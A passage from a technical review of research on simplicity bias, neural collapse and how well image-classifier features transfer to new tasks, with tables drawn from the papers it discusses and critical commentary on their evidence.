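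*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the choice between cues through data compression. An ideal compressor minimises the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose an easy rule takes 10 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a hard rule takes 500 bits and is always right. Correcting the easy rule takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the hard rule needs fewer bits in total after roughly 1,045 examples. In the paper's experiments, as the amount of data grew, networks switched between cues in the same order as an ideal compressor.

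In this account, more data favors the harder rule only if the easy rule makes errors. If both rules are always right, the easy one takes fewer bits to describe however large the training set is, and describing both would add bits without correcting any errors. An ideal compressor would therefore leave out a redundant cue. This prediction is about the rule a network follows, and its hidden layers may still contain information that the rule doesn't need.

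### Whether losing cues disappear

In several analyses, classifiers learn the misleading cue first. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that, in a small convolutional network, the misleading feature grows rapidly while the intended one barely changes from its starting value. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), scores based on misleading features converged much faster than those based on the intended ones.

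*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that training first favours a linear shortcut over an XOR cue. In an idealised model of a single neuron, the XOR cue later overtakes the shortcut, and the paper's experiments with real networks showed a similar reversal. This reversal has not yet been proved for whole networks. A cue that seems lost early in training may therefore be learned later, at least when the shortcut leaves some errors to correct.

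A linear probe can fail to find a cue that the network still represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a linear probe can score poorly on two rare features in superposition, even though a non-linear decoder usually recovers both. Hermann and Lampinen used non-linear probes on their XOR cue, so they are less likely to have missed it for this reason.

In *Hidden not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a small autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs, after its output for one feature had stopped activating. Restoring a single offset alone partly recovered the feature, because its signal was still present but below the output's activation threshold. Training the other outputs could weaken that signal further, even when the inactive output contributed nothing to the loss, but more flexible predictors could still detect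 what remained.

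## Collapse and transfer to new tasks

Developers often reuse a trained network for a new task. They may freeze its feature extractor and train a linear probe, or fine-tune the network by continuing to train every layer. A probe can only use what the frozen features contain, so it can test whether collapse on the first task has removed information that the second task needs.

Collapse could plausibly help or hurt transfer to new tasks. Tight clusters are easy to learn from, because a few examples are enough to locate each one. But if a network maps every car to nearly the same point, its features keep little information for telling one model of car from another.

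### Why collapse might help

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse explains why networks trained on many classes can learn new ones from a handful of examples, a task known as few-shot learning. They measure collapse for a pair of classes by

$$V=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_1+\mathrm{Var}_2}{2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2},$$

where each variance is the average squared distance of a class's features from their mean. Two classes that each have a variance of 1, with means 10 apart, have $V=0.01$.

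They first prove that if $V$ is small on the training examples, it is also small on new examples of the same classes, with a gap that typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ examples per class. They then treat the classes themselves as random samples. If the training classes and the new classes come from the same distribution, $V$ should be similar for both, with a gap that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{l}$ for $l$ training classes. Finally, they show that a small $V$ makes few-shot learning easy. Given $k$ new classes and $n$ examples of each, a classifier that picks the nearest class mean has an expected error of at most

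$$16\,(k-1)\,V\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

For five classes with five examples each, the bound is about $77V$, so $V$ must be below about 0.01 for the bound to beat random guessing, which is wrong 80% of the time. The bound is much lower if each class spreads equally in all directions, because the 1 in the brackets becomes $1/p$ for $p$ features. With 256 features and $V=0.01$, the error is at most 13%.

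The bound for new classes depends on the smallest distance between the means of any two possible classes, and it becomes useless as that distance approaches zero. If a network had discarded the features that distinguish two new classes, their means would nearly coincide. The theorem therefore assumes that the network still separates the new classes, which is the point in dispute.

Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes from each of four image datasets. They then froze the feature extractors and fitted a linear classifier to tasks with five new classes. During training, $V$ fell on the training images, on new images of the same classes and on the new classes. It stayed much higher on the new classes than on the training classes, except on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters.

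With five examples per class, their simplest version scored 72.0% on Mini-ImageNet, 81.5% on CIFAR-FS and 57.2% on FC-100, three standard few-shot benchmarks. The best methods in their comparison scored 82.1%, 86.9% and 60.9%. A follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), again found that few-shot accuracy correlated strongly with collapse.

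### Training images and new images

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that collapse happens on the training set but not on new images. They distinguish a strong and a weak form of collapse on new images. In the strong form, the network maps every new image to the point for its most likely class. This is unrealistic because a network trained on ten images would then have to classify all other images as well as the best possible classifier. In the weak form, the network maps every new image to one of the class points, possibly the wrong one.

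They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The variation within classes, relative to the distances between class means, became far smaller on the training images than on the test images. It never became negligible on the test images, so neither form of test collapse occurred.

This doesn't contradict Galanti and colleagues' measurements, because the two groups define collapse differently. Hui and colleagues fix the size of the training set and ask what happens as training continues indefinitely. Galanti and colleagues' guarantees become tight only as the number of training examples grows. Variation on new images can fall considerably during training, as they found, and still level off above zero.

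A larger training set can increase collapse on test images while reducing it on training images. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, variation fell on the test images but rose on the training images. They stopped each run at a fixed, very low training loss, and they expect variation on the training images to vanish for every training-set size if training continued forever. They also caution that lower variation on test images isn't an independent cause of better accuracy, since networks that classify new images more accurately tend to have it.

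Their argument against collapse in transfer starts from an extreme case. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and maps every image to one of two points. A classifier that uses only these features can't exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten classes, because it has to guess among five classes at each point.

Probes on real networks can far exceed the accuracy that exact collapse would allow. In the coarse-label experiment of Yang and colleagues, exact collapse would have limited the probe to 50% accuracy, but it scored much higher. Networks trained on natural groups kept less detail, however.

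Hui and colleagues tested natural groups too. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate animals from objects, saved it at several points during training, and fine-tuned each saved version to recognise eight of the original classes. They did the same with a small network that first learned to separate odd digits from even ones. In both cases, the more collapsed versions ended with lower accuracy on the new task.

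The more collapsed versions had generally trained for longer, so something else that changes during training could have caused the decline. Fine-tuning also alters the features, so this tests how good a starting point each version was. Hui and colleagues did not report linear probe results because the probes were much less accurate.

Galanti and colleagues saw a similar effect of long training. When they chose a network from the first 60 epochs instead of averaging over epochs 90 to 100, accuracy on Mini-ImageNet rose from 72.4% to 74.7%. They chose early networks to avoid overfitting to the training images and classes.

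### Losses that separate classes more

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared nine training losses. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each loss and tested the frozen features with linear probes on eight other datasets. Their index of class separation is 1 minus the ratio of the average cosine distance within classes to the average over all pairs of images. It equals 1 when all images in each class have features in the same direction.

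| Training loss | Class separation | ImageNet | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.35 | 77.0% | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 0.42 | 77.6% | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Extra weight decay on the last layer | 0.57 | 77.7% | 70.6% | 50.3% | 92.4% |
| Cosine softmax | 0.64 | 77.9% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 0.85 | 77.2% | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

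Across the nine losses, class separation and average transfer accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93. Ordinary cross-entropy gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the most transferable features.

Different losses could affect transfer for other reasons, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature within one loss, cosine softmax. This loss computes scores by dividing the cosines between features and class weights by the temperature, which is a constant. If the correct class's cosine is 0.1 higher than those of the other 999 classes, the network gives the correct class a probability of 96% at a temperature of 0.01, but only 0.3% at 0.08. Training at a higher temperature therefore pushes the classes further apart.

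As the temperature rose from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.5%, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and probe accuracy on Cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of losses, because the networks differed only in temperature and had about the same ImageNet accuracy.

The damage was mostly in the last layers. Networks trained with different losses had similar features through about the first two thirds of their layers. After fine-tuning, the network trained with squared error scored 91.4% on Cars and the one trained with cross-entropy scored 91.3%, although their probe accuracies had differed by 45 points. Either the earlier layers still held the information the task needed, or the network relearned it during fine-tuning.

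Some of the losses that transferred badly also produced much sparser features. Fewer than 25% of last-layer activations were non-zero with squared error, cosine softmax and one other loss, compared with 92.8% with ordinary cross-entropy.

These results concern degrees of class separation, and the cross-entropy networks were far from collapsed. Their separation peaked early in training and then fell. The results don't show that the networks dropped redundant cues. Telling car models apart depends on details that vary within ImageNet's broader vehicle classes, so a network can lose those details without losing a redundant cue for any ImageNet label.

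### Weight decay and transfer

Zhang and Bottou used weight decay to illustrate how training can impoverish features. They trained a ResNet-18 on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with and without weight decay, and then trained a linear probe on the other dataset.

| Training and test | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, probed on CIFAR-100 | 49.7% | 29.2% |
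| Trained and tested on CIFAR-100 | 70.4% | 76.8% |
| Trained on CIFAR-100, probed on CIFAR-10 | 78.9% | 75.9% |

Weight decay improved accuracy on the original task and reduced it on the new one, both when a network trained on ten classes had to distinguish a hundred and when one trained on a hundred had to distinguish ten. Accuracy on the new task fell by 20.5 points in the first case but only 3 points in the second.

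Zhang and Bottou cite neural collapse in discussing this experiment, but they did not measure it. Weight decay plausibly made the features collapse further. Zhang and Bottou trained with SGD for 200 epochs, and Papyan and colleagues saw collapse with the same optimiser in runs of 350 epochs. However, Zhang and Bottou also used data augmentation, which increases the variation within classes. They give the weight decay as 0.0005 beside the results but as 0.00004 in the description of the setup, so it is unclear how strong the penalty was.

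Collapse may not occur in training runs of ordinary length. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tracked NC1 while training image and text classifiers on four datasets with misleading cues, including Waterbirds and CelebA. It found no strong evidence of collapse on any of the four within the usual number of training steps.

The experiment therefore shows that weight decay can make features much less useful to a probe, but it doesn't identify collapse as the cause. Weight decay also changes the scale of the features, which affects how fast a probe learns. Gradient descent is slow to use directions in which the features vary little, so a probe trained for a fixed time can miss information that is still present. Zhang and Bottou normalised the features before the probe in their ImageNet experiments to make tuning easier, but they don't mention doing so here. Measuring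 NC1 in both networks and training the probes on rescaled features would help separate these explanations.

### Controlling the degree of collapse

More recent work changes the degree of collapse on purpose. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) argue that collapse hurts transfer, in which a probe learns to classify unfamiliar images, but helps detection, in which the network has to recognise that an image belongs to none of its training classes. They say collapse helps detection because tight clusters leave more room between familiar and unfamiliar images.

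Their design divides the two jobs between layers. The main network, or encoder, has a penalty that keeps its features spread out. For a batch of $N$ images with features $\bar z_n$, scaled to length one, the penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\Big(\min_{i\ne n}\|\bar z_n-\bar z_i\|\Big).$$

It grows without limit as any image approaches its nearest neighbour, so it prevents complete collapse. A projector on top of the encoder, with two layers whose weights form fixed simplexes, encourages collapse.

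Harun and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A higher NC1 value means less collapse.

| Network and layer | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, ordinary training | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
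| VGG17, new design, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17, new design, projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ViT-Tiny, ordinary training | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| ViT-Tiny, new design, encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny, new design, projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

Within each new network, the more collapsed layer was better at detection and worse at transfer. But the encoder and projector differ in more than collapse. The projector's only input is the encoder's output, so it can lose information but not add any.

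Comparisons between networks fit the theory less well. The encoder of ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, was far less collapsed than the ordinary network but transferred no better. Its projector was slightly less collapsed than the ordinary network by NC1 but better at detection. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error in the VGG17 design left the encoder's NC1 almost unchanged, at 2.27, but raised its transfer error from 41.9% to 59.6%.

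Most of VGG17's improvement in transfer probably came from using group normalisation instead of the more common batch normalisation. Removing only the spreading penalty lowered transfer accuracy by 2.7 points. Switching to batch normalisation lowered it by 10.1 points and also made the encoder more collapsed. Some of that larger drop may have a cause other than collapse, because batch normalisation rescales features using statistics from the training data, which Harun and colleagues note may not suit other datasets. Removing the spreading penalty is a cleaner test, and its result suggests that reducing collapse improves transfer modestly.

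Fixing the projector's weights as simplexes, instead of training them, reduced the detection error from 74.0% to 65.1%. NC1 alone doesn't explain this either. A projector with one layer instead of two had a slightly lower NC1, 0.38, but a detection error of 87.4%. Its NC2 value was worse, so the arrangement of the classes may matter as well as how tightly they cluster.

Detection also requires that images from unfamiliar classes not collapse onto the class means. If a network mapped every possible image exactly to one of those means, an unfamiliar animal would have the same features as a familiar one, and no threshold could separate them.

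### Which classes collapse, and how far apart the tasks are

Much of the dispute is between claims about different sets of classes. When Galanti and colleagues trained on more classes, the training classes became less collapsed, the new classes became more collapsed, and few-shot accuracy rose. Their results link good transfer to tight clusters of the new classes. In these runs, transfer also improved as the training classes became less collapsed, which is compatible with the finding of Kornblith and colleagues that separating the training classes more strongly hurts transfer.

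According to *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), a 2023 study found that limiting collapse during the original training improved transfer, then introduced fine-tuning methods that encourage collapse on the new data.

*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) studies networks trained without labels and requires new classes to have small variation only along the directions that matter for the decision. Suppose two classes have means at $(5,0)$ and $(-5,0)$, with a standard deviation of 0.1 horizontally and 10 vertically. Then $V$ is about 1, which suggests almost no collapse, but a vertical boundary separates the classes almost perfectly. The vertical variation could still be useful for another task. But it makes few-shot learning harder for a nearest-mean classifier, because a handful of examples gives a poor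 estimate of each mean's vertical coordinate.

Transfer also depends on how close the new task is to the original one. Kornblith and colleagues used 40,000 new images to relearn the original ImageNet classes from frozen features. On this task the ranking reversed. Ordinary cross-entropy gave the worst features, and losses with more class separation did substantially better. They concluded that the more separated features are overfitted to the training classes, not to the training images.

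The Pets dataset lies between these extremes. Of its 37 breeds of cats and dogs, 25 are also ImageNet classes, and accuracy improved when training separated classes slightly more than ordinary cross-entropy does. When Kornblith and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.01 to 0.08, accuracy fell by 2.4 points on Pets and by 37.2 on Cars. This pattern supports the role of distance, but the datasets also differ in difficulty and in how fine their distinctions are, so it doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

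Distance doesn't explain all the conflicting results. Kornblith and colleagues cite one study in which increasing class separation improved few-shot accuracy on Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS, and another in which a change to the loss reduced separation but raised few-shot accuracy. Tight clusters help few-shot learning, but losing detail hurts it, and the better balance may depend on how training changes the separation.

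## Combining the features of separately trained networks

A transfer test on one network can show that its features lack information a new task needs, but not whether a second network, trained on the same images in the same way, would have had it. Zhang and Bottou tested this by training several networks that differed only in their random seed, which affects things like the starting weights and the order of the training images. They joined the networks' last-layer features into one vector and trained a linear probe on it.

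### When two representations carry equivalent information

Their framework compares representations by how well a linear classifier can use them. For a representation $\Phi$ and data from a distribution $P$, the lowest expected loss that any linear classifier can reach is

$$C_P^*(\Phi)=\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell\big(w^\top\Phi(x),\,y\big)\big].$$

Adding features can't raise this loss, because the classifier can give them zero weight. If adding $\Phi_1$ to $\Phi_2$ lowers the loss, then $\Phi_1$ contains information that $\Phi_2$ lacks. The two representations carry equivalent information if $\Phi_1$, $\Phi_2$ and their union all have the same lowest loss.

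Combining $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ can improve a classifier even when their losses are equal. Suppose wheels and headlights are each visible in 90% of car photographs, but not always the same ones. A wheel detector and a headlight detector could then be equally accurate, and a classifier that used both would be more accurate than either.

Zhang and Bottou preferred this definition to mutual information because features computed from the raw pixels can't contain more information about the label than the pixels do. The feature extractor puts that information into a format that a simple classifier can use.

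Their main theorem concerns ideal training, which finds a representation with the lowest possible expected loss on $P$, with no limit on the number of features. If two runs both reach this minimum, the union of their features is also a representation, so its loss can't be lower, and adding features never raises the loss. The union and both runs therefore have the same loss, and the two runs carry equivalent information. Averaging their classifiers then gains nothing either.

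The equivalence holds only for $P$. A wheel feature and a headlight feature can be equivalent on the training photographs but not on new ones that hide the headlights. The theorem allows separately trained networks to differ on new data in this way, but it doesn't imply that they will, since both might have learned the wheel feature.

### Ten networks that differ only in seed

In the main experiment, Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs. They then trained linear probes on ImageNet and on three new tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

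| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| Two, trained separately | 47 million | 77.6% | 43.3% | 76.1% | 91.9% |
| Four, trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 93.1% |
| Ten, trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% | 93.8% |
| Four, trained jointly | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% | 90.6% |
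| One, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% | 92.1% |

Joining the features of ten networks raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on ImageNet and 11.7 on iNaturalist. Room for improvement explains only part of this difference, because the share of errors removed also varied. It was 11% on ImageNet, 19% on iNaturalist, 24% on CIFAR-100 and 34% on CIFAR-10.

The gain on ImageNet contradicts only the ideal form of the theorem. Real training uses a finite dataset and doesn't find the best possible representation, so separately trained networks carry only roughly equivalent information. Combining ten networks instead of two added just 0.8 points on ImageNet but 6.4 on iNaturalist.

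The deeper ResNet-152 gave a similar result. Joining ten copies raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.9% to 80.2% and iNaturalist accuracy from 39.7% to 52.7%. Joining also helped networks trained without labels. Five ResNet-50s trained with SwAV raised iNaturalist accuracy from 42.4% to 49.1%, compared with 48.1% for a single network with five times as many parameters as the five combined. SwAV has no class labels for the features to collapse onto, so the benefit of joining networks doesn't depend on neural collapse.

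### Four branches trained together

Zhang and Bottou also trained four ResNet-50s jointly, as branches of a single network with one classifier and one loss. The architecture matched that of the four separately trained networks, but the iNaturalist probe reached 41.9% instead of 46.6%.

One branch learned most of what was useful for classification. Linear classifiers fitted separately to the four branches scored 74%, 9%, 1% and 0.4% on the ImageNet training images, where guessing would score 0.1%. With two branches, the scores were 74% and 18%.

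Zhang and Bottou attribute this to optimisation dynamics but do not test a specific mechanism. Gradient starvation would produce the same pattern, because the branches share a single prediction error. Once the fastest branch has reduced that error, the others receive a weaker signal. Separately trained networks each have their own error, so one network's progress does not weaken the signal to another.

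The 74% figure also suggests that these networks were far from the terminal phase of training, which Papyan and colleagues found began at 99.6% training accuracy on ImageNet. If the networks lack some features, they probably lost them, or failed to learn them, before full collapse could occur.

### Dimension, optimisation and noise

Joining four networks gives the probe 8,192 features instead of 2,048, and the extra dimensions alone might help. But they also have a cost. Liu and Jiang (2026), in *When More Foundation Models Means Less*, split a probe's error into the lowest error possible with the given features and the extra error from fitting a classifier to limited data. New features can't raise the first part, but they can raise the second. For a least-squares probe with $k$ features and $n$ examples, the expected error is

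$$\nu^2\,\frac{n-1}{n-k-1},$$

where $\nu^2$ is the error that would remain with the best possible weights. With 1,000 examples, the fraction is 1.11 for 100 features and 2.0 for 500. Features that bring no new information therefore make such a probe worse, though a penalty on its weights can limit the damage.

The four-times-wider network also has 8,192 features but scored only 38.7% on iNaturalist, so the number of features can't explain the result by itself. But the jointly trained network beat a single ResNet-50 by 4.0 points on iNaturalist, even though three of its branches could barely classify ImageNet images. So nearly half of the 8.7-point gain from four separate networks might be possible without training the extra networks well.

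Distillation gives further evidence that joined networks don't do better simply because they have more feature dimensions. Zhang and Bottou trained one ResNet-18, with the same number of features as an ordinary one, to reproduce the outputs of five others. They tested it on tasks that required telling apart five new bird species from one example of each. An ordinary network scored 69.2%, while the five joined networks and the distilled network both scored 76.2%, so a single network can evidently hold what the five learned.

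The comparison between joint and separate training has a different weakness. The joint network did no better on ImageNet than a single ResNet-50, so it was poorly trained even for its own task. Its lower score on iNaturalist may come from poor training rather than a tendency to drop redundant features.

The wide network avoids this objection. It had as many features as the four separate networks combined and four times as many parameters. It was slightly more accurate on ImageNet but scored 7.8 points lower on iNaturalist. This is the most informative comparison in the experiment, though it is imperfect because a wider network may separate the training classes more strongly, and Kornblith and colleagues found that stronger separation makes features less transferable.

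Joint training doesn't always do worse than separate training. SimSiam trains a network, without labels, to give similar features to two altered copies of an image. Zhang and Bottou used it to train ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and then probed them on CIFAR-100. With two networks, separate training gave higher accuracy (59.4% against 55.7%), but with four, joint training did (64.4% against 63.1%).

Noise averaging is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because in this framework both a new cue and another noisy copy of an old one count as new information.

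If the networks held copies of the same features with independent noise, combining two would halve the noise variance and combining ten would remove 90% of it. If accuracy rose in proportion, two networks would give 56% of the gain from ten. In the table, they gave 72% of it on ImageNet but only 46% on iNaturalist. The iNaturalist gain therefore continued for longer than simple averaging predicts, which is consistent with later networks still adding new information. However, accuracy may not rise in proportion to the drop in variance.

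A better test would be to predict one network's features from another's with a linear formula, then check whether the remainder helps to identify species, which it would not if it were pure noise.

### Snapshots from a single run

Zhang and Bottou also joined features from different moments of one training run. They trained a ResNet-18 with a large learning rate of 0.8 for at least 1,000 epochs, saved five snapshots 200 epochs apart, and tested them on five-way tasks with one example per class. The accuracies with a linear classifier were:

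| Features | New bird species | New classes from Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single snapshot | 59.7% | 52.8% |
| Five snapshots, joined | 72.6% | 61.9% |
| One ordinary network | 63.4% | 55.2% |
| Five separately trained networks, joined | 67.0% | 58.4% |

They conclude that training discovers diverse features and then abandons them. The result counts against the simplest alternative, that a network gradually adds to the features it already has. If the last snapshot contained everything useful from the earlier ones, joining all five should have helped much less.

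But the experiment doesn't support a claim as strong as "abandoned". At a constant learning rate of 0.8, the weights never settle, so each snapshot is probably a noisy version of what the network has learned. Even the best snapshot was worse than an ordinary network. Joining five snapshots gained 12.9 points on the bird species, compared with 3.6 for five ordinary networks, but noisier features should gain more from averaging. With a cosine-based classifier instead, the five separate networks did better than the five snapshots (76.2% against 73.7%).

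A probe trained on one example per class also depends heavily on the scale of each feature. A feature that has weakened but is still present may be useless to such a probe, yet easy to recover with more data. The snapshot experiment didn't follow individual cues, so it doesn't show that training abandons features. To show that, researchers would have to find a cue that a probe can detect at epoch 200 but a well-trained probe can't detect at epoch 1,000.

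A single ResNet-18 distilled from the five snapshots scored 68.4% on the bird species with a linear classifier and 75.2% with cosine similarity, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain any loss.

### Fine-tuning in two stages

The advantage of joined networks almost disappeared when Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned them in the ordinary way, training every layer of all the networks under one loss. On iNaturalist, ten joined networks reached 64.4%, compared with 64.2% for a single ResNet-50. They suggest that a single round of fine-tuning impoverishes initially rich features, much as joint training does.

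The remedy is to fine-tune each network separately on the new task, then freeze the networks, join their features and train a final linear classifier. With ten networks, this two-stage method reached 69.1% accuracy on iNaturalist, compared with 67.0% for the four-times-wider network after ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of the ten networks from 86.7% to 88.5%.

However, the final classifier starts as the average of the ten separate classifiers and trains for only one epoch with a very small learning rate. The two-stage method is therefore close to an ordinary ensemble by design, and ensembles of the fine-tuned networks did almost as well. The result is a good reason to fine-tune networks separately, but it is weak evidence that the networks hold different cues.

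The gain was smaller with SEER, a family of networks trained without labels on a billion Instagram images. Joining four SEER networks of different sizes, with 2.3 billion parameters in total, gave 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet after two-stage fine-tuning. The largest of the four reached 85.2% alone.

### A hospital outside the training data

Camelyon17 tests a change in the data while the task stays the same. It contains tissue images from five hospitals, and the task is to recognise tumours. Zhang and Bottou used three hospitals for training and a fourth, unseen one for the test. Without any data from outside the training hospitals for tuning, the results over five runs were:

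| Features | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 66.6% | 9.8 |
| Two networks, joined | 74.3% | 8.0 |
| Five networks, joined | 75.0% | 2.7 |
| Twenty networks, joined | 76.5% | 0.5 |

Most of the ten-point improvement comes between the first two rows, where the procedure also changed. The first row is copied from an earlier paper, while the others use a new linear classifier on frozen features. Going from two networks to twenty with the same procedure raised the average by only 2.2 points. That rise could be chance, because the two-network results have a standard deviation of 8.0 over five runs, which gives their average a standard error of about 3.6 points.

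The fall in variation is much clearer. Results from repeated training runs differed widely at the new hospital, and combining many of the networks made the outcome predictable. The wide differences support the claim that separately trained networks can differ in ways that matter on new data. But averaging would reduce the variation whether the networks relied on different cues or on noisy versions of the same ones.

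Changing the seed also seems to be an inefficient way to find new features. Bonsai, an earlier method by Zhang, Bottou and a colleague, reweights the training data so that a later round of training can't rely on the features already found. With only two such rounds, it reached 78.2%, more than the twenty networks with different seeds.

### Very large dropout

Training many networks takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and Bottou later looked for a way to get similar benefits from one. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with dropout, which sets randomly chosen features to zero at each training step. They applied it to the last-layer features at a rate of 90%, far above the usual rates.

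Suppose a network has $k$ features that each predict the label perfectly. With a dropout rate of 90%, the probability that at least one feature survives is $1-0.9^k$, which is 10% for one feature, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. A network that uses many redundant features therefore has a lower training loss than one that relies on a single feature. But twenty copies of a wheel detector reduce the training loss as much as twenty different cues, so dropout doesn't guarantee that the network will use both wheels and headlights.

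Fine-tuning with very large dropout was tested on four collections of images, each divided into four parts that differ in style or setting, such as photographs and sketches of the same animals. Networks were fine-tuned on three parts and tested on the fourth. A ResNet-50 averaged 72.0% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, 72.9% at best with an ensemble or averaged weights, and 74.0% with very large dropout. For a large vision transformer, dropout raised average accuracy from 70.5% to 71.4%.

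The method works only if the network already has useful features. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, the best dropout rate was about zero. Very large dropout added 0.6 points with a network pretrained in a simple way, and 2.0 points with one pretrained on more varied versions of the same images. They infer that fine-tuning mostly uses existing features, including some in the inner layers, and can't easily create new ones.

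If they are right, a single pretrained network contains more redundant features than its own classifier or ordinary fine-tuning uses. This seems to conflict with the claim that a single training run discards them, but both can be true if the last layer loses features that earlier layers keep. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. It reports that combining several layers of one model can provide diverse features, as can combining several models.

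In *High-Rate Mixout*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) independently tested very large dropout on the same four collections and a fifth, but did not reproduce its benefit. Very large dropout averaged 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 68.8% for an ensemble of 18 models. They trained with Adam instead of SGD and for half as many steps, which they suggest could explain the difference. The choice of pretrained weights may also matter, given how much the benefit varied in the original experiments.

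Their method, Mixout, temporarily returns a random 80% of a ResNet-50's weights to their pretrained values at each step. A single network trained this way reached 69.1%, slightly better than the 18-model ensemble. For a small vision transformer, the ensemble did better (67.0% against 66.3%). Preserving a pretrained network's features during fine-tuning can therefore work about as well as combining many fine-tuned copies of the network.

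### Large pretrained models

Recent tests on large pretrained models combine networks that differ in architecture, training data and objective, so they don't isolate the effect of the seed. They do show how much another network's features can add to those of a strong network.

In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on frozen image encoders with 16 labelled images per class, and averaged the accuracy over 11 datasets. They started with models trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, and added the features of DINOv3, a model trained on images without labels. Adding DINOv3 helped stronger models less. It raised CLIP's accuracy by 6.5 points but that of PE-Core-L, the strongest model, by only 0.6.

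Much of CLIP's gain comes from adding a better model, DINOv3, which reached 86.2% alone. The last column of this table compares each combination with the better of its two members.

| First model | Alone | With DINOv3 | Gain over first model | Gain over better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.6% | 87.1% | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| SigLIP | 85.0% | 88.3% | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| PE-Core | 87.0% | 88.9% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
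| PE-Core-L | 90.8% | 91.4% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

By this measure the gains are between 0.6 and 2.1 points, and they no longer decline steadily as the first model gets stronger. *How to Embed Matters* (2026), a study of models for Earth-observation images, draws the same distinction. Joining two models, DINO and MAE, improved the overall score substantially, but mainly because each was better at different tasks. On any one task, the combination was only slightly better than the stronger model, and sometimes worse.

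Combining models trained in similar ways helped less. CLIP and SigLIP both learn from images and text, and adding CLIP to SigLIP raised SigLIP's accuracy by only 0.5 points. A single larger model could also make combining unnecessary, since PE-Core-L alone outperformed the smaller PE-Core combined with DINOv3.

The benefit of combining features didn't always carry over to new kinds of data, where redundant features should be most valuable. Bensaid and colleagues trained probes on ImageNet and tested them on four altered versions of it, including sketches. Adding DINOv3's features raised PE-Core's average from 70.3% to 71.9% but lowered PE-Core-L's from 82.8% to 81.8%.

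Liu and Jiang combined up to six frozen encoders, adding them in a fixed order. With ten training images per class, CLIP alone reached 60.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, CLIP with DINOv2 reached 80.1%, and all six reached 79.9%. On traffic signs, adding DINOv2 to CLIP lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 51.5%. With the full training set, the best combination for traffic signs had five encoders, which suggests that the probe needed more data to use the extra features. But for identifying the country where a photograph was taken, CLIP alone was best even with the full training set.

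## Why ensembles beat their members

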